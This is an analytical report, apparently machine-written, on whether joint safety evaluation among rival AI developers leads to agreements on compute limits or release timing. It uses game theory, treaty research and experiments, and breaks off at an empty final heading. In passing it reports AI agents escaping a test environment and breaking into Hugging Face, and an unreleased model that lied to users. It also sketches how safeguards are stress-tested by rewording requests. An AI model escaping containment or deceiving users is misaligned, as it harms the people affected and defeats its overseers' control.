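# Do joint AI evaluation bodies among rival developers lead to later agreements on compute or release?

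## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They sell competing products, but several have also worked together on safety since 2023. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. In early December 2026 both companies joined Google and five other technology firms in backing a US government call to upgrade encryption, after AI developers told the government about weaknesses in some systems now in use. Arab News called their joint statement rare (*Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*).

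There are only proposals on computing power and the timing of releases. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call within days, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a London law firm's digest of the month. By early December no group of rival developers had announced a compute ceiling or a shared rule on when to release a model.

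The question is whether existing cooperation among rival developers makes agreements on compute or release more likely. We use "carry-over" to mean the effect in which working together on something easy makes it easier for rivals to agree on something hard. Many people who set up joint work on AI safety hope for carry-over, and some base their plans on it.

### What developers test, and what they do together

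A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, usually a set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the results. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model can do at its best. Testers might give it a program with a known security hole and record whether it finds a way in. Others measure tendencies, meaning what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Testers might set an ordinary office task, leave a forbidden shortcut open, and count how often the model takes it. Fladgate recounts a bad tendency that OpenAI found in internal testing of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it decided in September 2026 not to release. The model was adept at lying to users. A third kind of evaluation tests safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to keep dangerous answers from users. A tester might reword a request for weapon instructions fifty ways to see whether any version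 gets through.

It matters whether companies share capability scores or safeguard test results. A high capability score is almost advertising for the developer. A failed safeguard test embarrasses the developer, and an attacker who obtained the results could learn which prompts get past the safeguards.

Joint evaluation is testing that competing developers design, carry out or share together. It includes cross-testing, in which each developer runs its own tests on the other's models. A joint body is a standing organisation or working group in which rivals do such work, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Incident response means telling others about a problem, containing it, fixing it and disclosing it after a model or its use has caused harm or nearly done so. Most of the 2026 debate has been influenced by an incident that July,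 when OpenAI agents (models that act with little supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

### Possible agreements, from cheap to expensive

Companies can support some agreements without changing anything they do. On 4 December 2026, for example, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, under which developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The backers did not design the principles to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

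Sharing test methods requires a company to give up a little more. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding deal of this kind. According to Fladgate, each would let the other probe its commercial models through the API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to a model, and would promise not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, in The Information, reported only that the companies had come near a deal. Access through the API would give away little, since paying customers already send requests to commercial models. But each company would lose some control over bad news, because a competitor would have a list of its faults. It would also show that competitor which dangers it tests for and how.

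Incident reports are riskier for developers to share because they concern real failures, and regulators, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers may read them. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which willing countries and other parties would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. He wanted them to "build confidence" before considering a wider framework, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The pilot is therefore intended to produce carry-over, but it is mainly for states, while the rivals in this report's question are companies.

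A company's candid incident report can become evidence against it unless the law provides limited-use protection, which restricts what officials may do with the report. Australia is the clearest example of this risk. Its government announced in November that it would require frontier developers to notify it of incidents, but the announcement did not address limited-use protection, as the law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Much of what companies tell each other and the public is still voluntary. For example, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

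A company that adopts a common testing standard gives up the freedom to choose which tests its models undergo. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI testing institute before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. A standard that required outside testing would have removed that choice. The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI have begun to accept a similar limit. They agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own standards authority.

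Standards of this kind bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that these evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Remedies under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two labs at once. The companies' concern is reasonable, but a testing standard does not delay a release, because a developer could run every test, publish a poor result and release the model anyway.

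A release norm, meaning a shared rule on when developers release, delay or withhold a model or a finding, takes that last option away. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) contains a version for legislators. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises it, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety could not be trained or used. A company that holds back a model loses sales and any ground a rival gains by shipping in the meantime. OpenAI accepted some of that loss on its own when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A shared norm is harder to accept than a company's own decision to hold back, because it would bind the company even when its managers thought the model good enough.

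Norms about findings require developers to give up less than norms about models do. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies said they had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that they have restricted access to the findings and are publishing neither their methods nor their timelines. This comes close to a release norm in practice, but the companies gave up mostly scientific credit by keeping quiet, and their products stayed on sale.

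A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power that developers use to train or run models, or on its growth. No rival developers are known to have agreed on one. Suppose three of them promise that until 2028 none will train a model with more than a fixed number of calculations. A company that keeps the promise may leave data centres it has already paid for partly idle. It also gives up models that nobody has trained yet, including any that would have been harmless. A compute limit therefore rules out a whole line of products before anyone has tested them, whereas a release norm holds back one product at a time, usually after a test has found a fault.

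Even Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, according to Diario TI. Anthropic has postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is a real delay, but it binds no other company, and Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The order is rough, since a rule to wait one week before release might well do a company less harm than an incident report that starts a lawsuit. The most important division is between testing standards and release norms. Agreements up to that point mostly risk embarrassment, take staff time and put some of a company's secrets at risk, while agreements beyond it reduce the company's sales, speed or capability. "Hard agreement" means an agreement of the second kind. American competition policy has a gap at about the same place. Mondaq's *AI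 Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the US antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, but that this statement does not necessarily settle what rivals may agree about the pace of development, output, capabilities or release timing.

### Why the order of events proves little

Suppose that rival developers set up a joint evaluation body and two years later agree on a release norm. The body may have led to the agreement, or a single scare may have led the developers to do both.

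An industry can form a safety body soon after an accident, as the history of nuclear power shows. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, and that December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve its safety. Public support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, which also recounts the accident and the institute's founding. The AI timeline looks similar. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have held working-group meetings on a standards body since that month, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

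A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Of 100 industries, 50 suffer a serious accident. Joint bodies are set up by 40 of those 50, and by 10 of the 50 that had no accident. In this example, the bodies have no effect. Whether or not they have a body, half of the industries with an accident and a tenth of the others go on to a hard agreement.

Among the 50 industries with a joint body, 21 then reach a hard agreement (20 of the 40 that had an accident and 1 of the 10 that did not). Among the 50 without a body, 9 do (5 of 10 and 4 of 40). Hard agreements are more than twice as common where there is a joint body, even though the bodies had no effect. The gap disappears when only industries that had an accident are compared, because half of them reach an agreement with or without a body. So the useful comparisons are between parties that went through the same scare, or between cases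 where cooperation began in calm times. One AI case partly fits the second kind. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic began talks on a cross-testing deal before the summer's run of security incidents, so those incidents cannot have started the talks.

Self-selection is a further problem. The companies that join a joint body may be the ones that were already willing to accept limits, so membership may reflect that willingness rather than create it. The current line-up mostly fits this explanation. The three companies planning the standards authority all have leading figures who endorsed a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued instead that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and the authority's first round of assessments will probably not cover Meta, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn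 that relays The Information's reporting. xAI is an exception. It is not among the three planners, although Musk also endorsed the slowdown and even proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release.

Selection can also have the opposite effect, because a company might join a joint body to prevent stricter rules. According to 李's summary, one person with experience of the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. If many members join to prevent stricter rules, a count of later agreements would understate how useful joint bodies could be with sincere members.

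There are also few AI cases, and they are recent. The oldest joint body dates from 2023, the cross-tests from 2025, and nearly everything else from the second half of 2026. Hard agreements may take a decade, so the lack of a compute limit in December 2026 is weak evidence that joint work does not lead to one. Much of the record also rests on anonymous sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that her outlet had not independently verified the plan. Older industries have longer records and known outcomes, so this report compares them with AI despite the differences.

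### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to an AI lab, a reactor operator and a seismologist.

1. What did the parties share, and at what cost? Access to a model that is already on sale is cheap. Access to an unreleased one, or an honest account of a failure, is not.
2. Did a harder agreement follow? It has to bind at least two rivals and cost them sales, speed or capability. A speech in favour of slowing down does not qualify, and neither does one company's decision to delay its own model.
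3. What else could explain it? Besides a common fright and willing members, government pressure is a candidate. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus on standards among themselves before it would get further involved, by 李's account.
4. What did competition do to it? Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list profit motives and competition at home and abroad among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A rival's launch can break an agreement that everybody meant to keep.

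Good evidence for carry-over would be a hard agreement that relies on the joint body's work, such as a release norm that takes effect when a model fails a test the members designed together. This evidence would be stronger if members signed while outsiders who had lived through the same scare refused, and if the members then kept to the agreement after a competitor released a model. Evidence against carry-over would be a joint body that ran for many years, through more than one scare, while its members agreed to nothing that outsiders had not also accepted.

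## How shared testing could lead to harder agreements

Joint testing can lead to harder agreements only if it changes what rivals know, expect or want. Companies that test together might learn which competitors keep their promises. They might also agree on measurements that a later rule could use. Their staff would get to know each other, and an early success could lead everyone to expect more. A series of small commitments might also make a large one less frightening. Most of these ideas are older than the AI industry and come from studies of the Cold War, European integration and laboratory games.

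Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies may face a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care over safety, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. They count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it can still compete in everything else. A compute limit would require more of a company than this, but the same reasoning applies.

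### Learning whether a rival will keep its word

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation. One is trust, which they define narrowly as confidence that the other company will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs: a large gain when everybody cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for a company that exploits the others' restraint, and a large loss when nobody cooperates.

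All five fit into one inequality. Company A is deciding whether to hold back a model, and p is the probability that company B will hold back its own. A's payoff is a if both hold back, b if only A does, c if only B does, and d if neither does. A should hold back when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that A gets a = 5 if both developers hold back, b = 0 if only A does, c = 4 if only B does and d = 2 if neither does. A should then hold back if it thinks p, the chance that B holds back, is more than two-thirds. A's choice depends on p because its best outcome is for both to hold back and its worst is to hold back alone.

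In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which deals mainly with the Cold War, the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how one side can raise the other's estimate of p. His answer was the costly signal, an act that a party intending to break its word would lose too much by imitating. American officials learned more from Moscow giving up missiles and pulling troops out of Afghanistan than from its friendly speeches, which a hostile government could also have made.

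Joining a testing group is a weak signal by this standard. Suppose 100 companies are willing to hold back if others do and 100 are not, so A's starting estimate that any one company is willing is 50%. Of the willing companies, 95 join the group, and so do 80 of the unwilling ones, because membership requires little and looks good. A's estimate for any member then rises only to 95 out of 175, or about 54%. A costly act, such as delaying a profitable model for months after a bad test result, separates willing companies from unwilling ones much better. If 70 of the willing companies and 10 of the unwilling ones would do it, A's estimate for a company that does rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. With the payoffs above, A would hold back at 87.5% but not at 54%.

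A learns more when a company refuses to join than when it joins. Only 5 willing companies stay out of the group, against 20 unwilling ones, so A should think a company that stays out is 20% likely to be willing. A group can make membership more informative by requiring more of its members. If members had to hand over unreleased models, perhaps 80 of the willing companies and 30 of the unwilling ones would join, and A's estimate that a member is willing would rise to 73%. But the group would have 110 members instead of 175, and the missing companies might be the ones whose restraint matters most.

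Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers, and real acts are harder to interpret than those in the example. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it sales. But a company with no interest in joint restraint might also hold back a model that lies to its users, because customers would leave. If 40 of the unwilling companies would have done the same, A's estimate would reach only 64%, just below the level A needs.

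Trust also stops helping when the gain from exploiting a rival is too large. If c is 8 instead of 4, A does better by releasing its model whatever B does, and no evidence of B's good intentions changes that. A would have reason to hold back only if penalties or the prospect of future dealings changed the payoffs, which competition also affects. Greater temptation seems to reduce trust as well. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) reports experiments with one-shot games of this kind, in which the temptation to defect affected cooperation more than risk or efficiency did. Higher temptation also made players expect less cooperation from their opponents.

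Shared testing could even leave rivals further from agreement than before. Askell and colleagues point out that trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves, so a company that shows less trust in a rival will usually get less in return. If one company leaked another's failed safeguard test to a journalist, the next round of tests might never happen. Askell and colleagues suggest that some willingness to forgive can keep a misunderstanding from escalating.

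### Common measurements

Askell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that companies coordinate on particular benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. They also warn that it may be unclear what counts as breaking a vague agreement. Companies could use a shared test to define this.

A release norm might bar members from releasing any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks until its developer has put certain protections in place. Whether a model passes that threshold can depend on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 20% chance of completing each task on any one attempt, a company that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20%. A company that allows ten attempts and counts a task as completed if any of them works will report about 89%, if the attempts are independent, so only the second company would need the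 protections before release. Companies that have already tested each other's models will have run into this sort of disagreement, and may have settled on the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and who checks the scores. Without that work, negotiators would have to start from scratch, probably in a hurry after an accident.

The weakness of this mechanism is that the companies agree on test methods while little depends on the results. Once a score can delay a product, each company has a reason to argue for the method that gives its own models better scores. A test that everyone accepted for research could become the main dispute in talks on a release norm. Safety tests also measure how models behave, so they don't provide the count of calculations that a compute limit needs.

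### Working ties, and what Europe's coal and steel suggest

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas, another political scientist, set out the best-known theory of how cooperation in one policy area carries over to others, which he called spill-over. Six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, and Haas thought this would lead them to cooperate further in two ways. A common market in coal works badly if each country sets its own freight rates, so officials would feel pressure to deal with transport too. And as trade unions, business groups and civil servants got used to working through the common authority, they would take more of their demands there and come to have an interest in its growth.

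Events partly supported Haas. The same six countries agreed on a general common market in 1957. But in 1954, about two years after the coal and steel authority began work, the French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army. Cooperation spread to other economic matters but not to defence, where governments had most to lose. Haas later became much more doubtful, and in the 1970s he described theories of regional integration as obsolescent.

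Under his theory, a release norm seems a more natural next step for AI than a compute limit. When a model fails a test that several companies designed together, they have to ask what the model's developer should do, and a release norm is one answer. A test of behaviour doesn't raise the question of how many chips a company may use. Unlike voluntary testing groups, the European authority could make decisions that bound its members.

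Working ties could still matter when rivals need to act fast, such as when somebody finds a dangerous flaw. Engineers who have run tests together know whom to call, and their companies may already have contracts and secure systems for exchanging results. But the people who build these ties are mostly researchers and policy staff, while chief executives, boards and large investors decide whether to give up a launch. Ties between safety teams won't help much if neither team has a say in the release date.

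### Precedent and small steps in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection, because the experimenter decides who gets the easy task first.

In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, Camerer and Knez (2000) tested whether success in an easy game carries over to a hard one, using 123 students at the University of Chicago and Caltech. The easy game was a coordination game, in which nobody gains by letting a partner down. Two partners each picked a number from 1 to 7. If both picked 7 they got $1.30 each, and if both picked 1 they got 70 cents each. Picking 7 was risky because a player who did so got only 10 cents if their partner picked 1.

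The hard game was a prisoner's dilemma, so a player could earn more by letting a partner down. If both players picked 7, they got $2.10 each. If one picked 1 and the other picked 7, the player who picked 1 got $2.70 and the partner got 90 cents. If both picked 1, they got $1.50 each.

In the main test, 24 students played the easy game five times with the same partner, and from the second round on all of them picked 7. They then played the dilemma, where 17 of the 24 (71%) picked 7 in the first round. A control group of 20 students played two series of the dilemma without playing the easy game. Only 3 picked 7 at the start of the first series and 6 at the start of the second. According to Camerer and Knez, this effect is much larger than most changes to the dilemma produce. But by the fifth round only 9 of the 24 still picked 7, and the other 15 picked 1. The students knew that the fifth round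 was the last, so nobody could punish them for what they did in it.

The experimenters also asked the students to guess their partners' choices. Before the first round of the dilemma, 20 of the 24 guessed 7. So the easy game had raised expectations, as the idea of precedent predicts. At least three students expected their partner to cooperate but did not cooperate themselves.

Carry-over largely disappeared when the second game looked different. Another 22 students played the same easy game, followed by a dilemma with three options, numbered 1 to 3, whose payoffs matched those of options 1, 4 and 7 in the longer version. Of the 22, 11 picked the most cooperative option, compared with 7 of 24 and then 10 of 24 in a control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Camerer and Knez concluded that precedents carry over best between games that look alike, but they left open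 whether the students had learned to cooperate or had only learned to expect the number 7. If the same holds for companies, a testing group might help most with a rule that uses the same tests, staff and vocabulary, and less with a compute limit, which would look like a new game.

Precedent also helped groups to grow. In a second experiment, Camerer and Knez put students straight into groups of three, and only one of seven groups reached the best outcome in the coordination game. Then they let four pairs play before adding a third student to each. The newcomer learned how the pair had played, and all four groups reached the best outcome in every round. The sample was very small, but the result gives some support to starting a joint body with two or three companies and admitting others later.

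In 1964, the sociologist Peter Blau described trust as growing through small commitments that increase slowly. Askell and colleagues recommend that rival AI companies build openness this way, because each step then offers only a small reward for cheating.

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested gradual steps with 256 people, mostly students, playing in groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In each round, the experimenters gave each player 20 points and asked for a set contribution, which the player could make in full or refuse. If all four contributed, each got the contribution back plus an equal profit. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their contributions. The players could not talk to each other, and after a failed round they did not learn how many had refused.

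In 18 groups, the contribution was high, usually 14 points, for all twelve rounds. In another 18, it was 2 points for six rounds and then jumped to the high level. In the last 18, it rose from 2 to 12 points in steps of 2 and reached the high level in round seven.

| How the contribution changed | Groups in which all four paid in the last round |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% |
| Low for six rounds, then high | 33.3% |
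| Raised step by step | 61.1% |

About 70% of the groups that jumped had succeeded at 2 points, but their success rate halved in a single round. A record of easy successes did not protect them from a sudden increase in stakes. The advantage of gradual steps over the jump is less certain than it appears in the table. It was statistically significant in round seven but fell just short of the usual threshold over all six high-stakes rounds (p = 0.06). Groups that failed once rarely recovered, which suggests that raising the stakes too soon is risky.

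The experimenters then shuffled everyone into new groups. In the first round, 86% of the people from the gradual groups paid, compared with 74% of the others. The gap was gone by the next round, after many people from the gradual groups had lost money to partners who refused to pay. Either they had learned to trust only particular people, or their trust in people in general lasted about one round.

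A company that breaks a compute limit profits because the others keep it, but a player who refused to pay in the Beijing experiment could not profit from the others' payments. Ye and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that did include this temptation, in which players met twice in a prisoner's dilemma (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006). The best results came from putting the smaller stakes first, but cooperation was still low in the second, high-stakes meeting. Small steps therefore seem better at overcoming the fear that a partner will fail than at overcoming the wish to take advantage of one.

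### What students can show about companies

The experiments show that people who have succeeded together on something easy expect more of each other afterwards and, for a while, act on that expectation. The experiments can't show how large this effect would be among AI developers or how long it would last.

The money was small, about $3 per person in Beijing, but this may matter less than it seems. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) looked at contestants on the television show Friend or Foe, who played a similar game once. Almost half cooperated, and the rate stayed the same for stakes from $200 to more than $10,000. However, a frontier model may be worth billions, and no experiment has had stakes close to that.

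Other differences between the students and companies are harder to dismiss. The students knew the exact payoffs, while a company can only guess what six months of delay would cost. Each student decided alone and played with their own winnings, whereas a chief executive answers to a board and may have lost the job by the time an agreement comes under strain. The games also lasted only about an hour. But companies can talk, sign contracts, bring in inspectors and exclude cheaters from later projects, none of which the students could do. Any of these could make cooperation last longer than it did in the laboratory.

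### Shallow agreements and deep ones

The best-known objection to carry-over comes from research on treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars noticed that governments keep most of their international agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that penalties matter little and that governments should concentrate on clear rules, technical help and openness. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted these findings but disputed the conclusion, arguing that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

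Downs and colleagues compared judging treaties by how often parties comply to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly by choosing easier music, so a listener has to allow for the difficulty of the piece. For treaties, they proposed measuring depth, meaning how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it.

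In one example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and consider a treaty to lower them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop both sides from cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. So good behaviour under the 5% treaty is weak evidence of what would happen under a 30% one.

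Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in real treaties. The second US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%, close to what both sides had planned. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging gases came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required those cuts. Where cooperation deepened, as in world trade and the European Union, enforcement also became stronger. For example, countries could block trade rulings against themselves before the creation of the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless every member rejects them.

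If this argument holds for AI, years of punctual meetings and completed cross-tests would be weak evidence that the same companies could keep to a compute limit. As with the 5% tariff cut, companies gain little by cheating on a cross-test through the API, so it can run smoothly even among companies that would quickly break a harder promise.

The argument still allows for shallow agreements to grow into deep ones. World trade rules and the European Union both began with modest commitments, and governments later turned the Montreal Protocol into a full phase-out of the main ozone-damaging gases. Downs and colleagues doubt that such growth can happen without enforcement, and the ozone treaty fits their view because it restricts trade with countries that stay outside. They also admit that much of their argument fails if the temptation to cheat is rarer in international affairs than they assume,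 and that they had no direct way to measure it. That exception seems unlikely to apply to AI developers, because releasing a model while rivals wait has clear rewards.

A joint body may also take the place of a hard agreement, even if nobody joined it for that purpose. After an accident, politicians can point to the new testing group, and the pressure that might have produced a release norm fades. This concern is weaker where no strict rule was likely, because the body then replaces nothing. It is strongest where officials have said they will wait to see what the industry comes up with, as the White House did in 2026.

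### Why a behaviour test cannot check a compute limit

Even companies that trust each other a good deal will want a way to check promises that require sacrifice. Shared testing doesn't provide this for a compute limit, because it examines what a model does, while the limit concerns how the developer made it.

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the company achieves in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 calculations a second, running at 40% of that speed, together do 4 × 10^19 calculations a second and would reach a ceiling of 10^26 calculations in about 29 days. A tester who asks the finished model questions sees none of these numbers. The tester can't infer the compute from the model's score either, because better data and methods let a company reach the same score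 with less compute. The test also covers only the model that the company hands over, so it would not reveal a larger one being trained elsewhere.

A compute limit would first have to define what counts. If it covered only pretraining, companies would shift effort to later stages of training or use existing models to produce training data. If it applied to each run separately, a company could stop after 28 days, save the model, and call the next 28 days a new run. The limit would have to apply to the total across all of a model's training stages and runs, and count the models that helped train it.

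Inspectors would then need to know where the chips are. This is fairly practical for big sites, because few companies make advanced AI chips and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, the 100,000 chips in the example would draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Rented chips spread over several cloud providers are harder to track.

The hardest part is finding out what developers are using their chips for. A developer with a million chips may use most of them to answer customers' requests, and a forbidden training run on a tenth of them could look the same from outside the building. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether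 they got the same snapshots. Monitoring chip sales would make it harder to train on undeclared chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader scheme with six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The layers overlap so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to break it. The scheme is meant for governments, which can compel access to a building, whereas rival companies would have to grant each other access by contract.

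Inspectors would also have to protect companies' secrets. Records of computing use show how many experiments a company runs and when its next model will be ready, which competitors would want to know. So the inspectors would have to be neutral and report little more than whether a company had kept to the limit. Existing joint work could help most here, because a testing body that had handled unreleased models for years without a leak would be a much more plausible home for such inspectors than a new organisation. Embedded evaluators might also see computing records in the course of their work, if their contracts allowed it.

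Even if inspectors catch a member cheating, the others still have to decide how to respond. Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as an example of an ambitious limit with weak checks. The treaty allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were about 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected. Companies that agreed on a compute limit would have to decide in advance what to do about a member that used 20% too much, and the obvious punishment, releasing the others from the limit, would end the agreement.

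A release norm is easier to check because everyone can see when a product goes on sale, and a shared test can show whether the model met the agreed conditions. Its weakness is that a developer could keep a model from its customers for six months, as agreed, while using it internally to build the next one.

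## How market competition changes the result

A developer that breaks an agreement profits until its rivals find out and respond. If being ahead in the market is profitable enough, that gain outweighs what the developer loses afterwards, and better inspection won't prevent the breach. A simple repeated game gives a rough estimate of how profitable being ahead must be for this to happen.

### A promise to keep every six months

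Suppose developers A and B have promised not to release a new model until it passes a shared safety test. Every six months, each either holds back as promised or races by releasing without waiting. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 1, because they spend heavily and split the same customers. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the hard game that Camerer and Knez's students played. A earns more by racing whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so in a single round both race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back. Trusting B to hold back is therefore not enough to make A hold back.

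Repetition can change this, because A now has future profits to lose. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's. d is below 1 because later money is worth less, and because the company or the rivalry may not last. With d = 0.8, holding back together in every period is worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 3 + ... = 15, while racing in every period is worth 5.

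Suppose A and B also agree that if one catches the other cheating, both will race from then on. Let q be the chance that B catches A in any period in which A cheats. If A cheats once, it earns 5 now, and its future is worth 5 if B catches it or 15 if B doesn't:

5 + 0.8 × [5q + 15(1 − q)] = 17 − 8q

Holding back is worth 15, so cheating doesn't pay if q is at least 0.25. In general, write T for the profit from racing alone, R for the profit when both hold back and P for the profit when both race. A should hold back when

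R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d)

which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

The threshold is the same for a company that plans to keep cheating until its rival catches it. Only one factor changes at a time in the table.

| Situation | T | R | P | d | Lowest q that keeps A honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Larger prize for racing alone | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 75% |
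| Shorter horizon | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 67% |
| An outsider takes sales from those who hold back | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Very large prize for racing alone | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | None is high enough |

With T = 12, the formula gives 112.5%, so A would cheat even if it knew B would catch it. Smaller changes can have a similar effect when combined. If T rises only to 6 while d falls to 0.7 and R to 2.5, B has to catch every breach.

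Stronger rivalry between A and B can help the agreement. If a full race would leave each of them with nothing instead of 1, the punishment for cheating is worse, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 25% to 17%. Competition harms the agreement most when it increases the gain from cheating or comes from a company that never joined.

### What joint evaluation can change

Joint evaluation mainly affects q, the chance that B notices a breach. Suppose B would notice a breach 10% of the time on its own and 40% of the time with a joint body. In the starting case, that increase is enough to sustain the agreement. With T = 9 it is not, because the companies would need 75%. The same testing programme could therefore support a release norm when competition is weak but not when it is strong.

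Detection matters most for breaches that are harder to see than an early launch, such as using a model internally or training it to do well on the shared test.

Joint evaluation might also change what companies believe about T. If A learns from a cross-test that B's unreleased model is nearly as good as its own, A can expect only a few weeks of extra sales from launching early. But A could also learn that it is far ahead, which makes an early launch more tempting. Testing can't make managers more patient or stop an outsider from selling.

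The formula assumes that B never accuses A wrongly, which is unrealistic because safety tests are noisy. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period, the required q rises from 25% to 35%. Two honest companies would then fall into a permanent race after about ten years on average. They could agree to race for only a year before cooperating again, but that milder punishment would deter cheating less. Permanent racing also hurts the company that imposes it, so a company that cheats might expect its rival to relent.

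The formula also gives only the conditions under which a promise can last. Permanent racing is stable too, since neither company gains by being the only one to hold back. Which outcome occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other, and joint work could influence those expectations as well.

### Adding a disaster that ends everyone's profits

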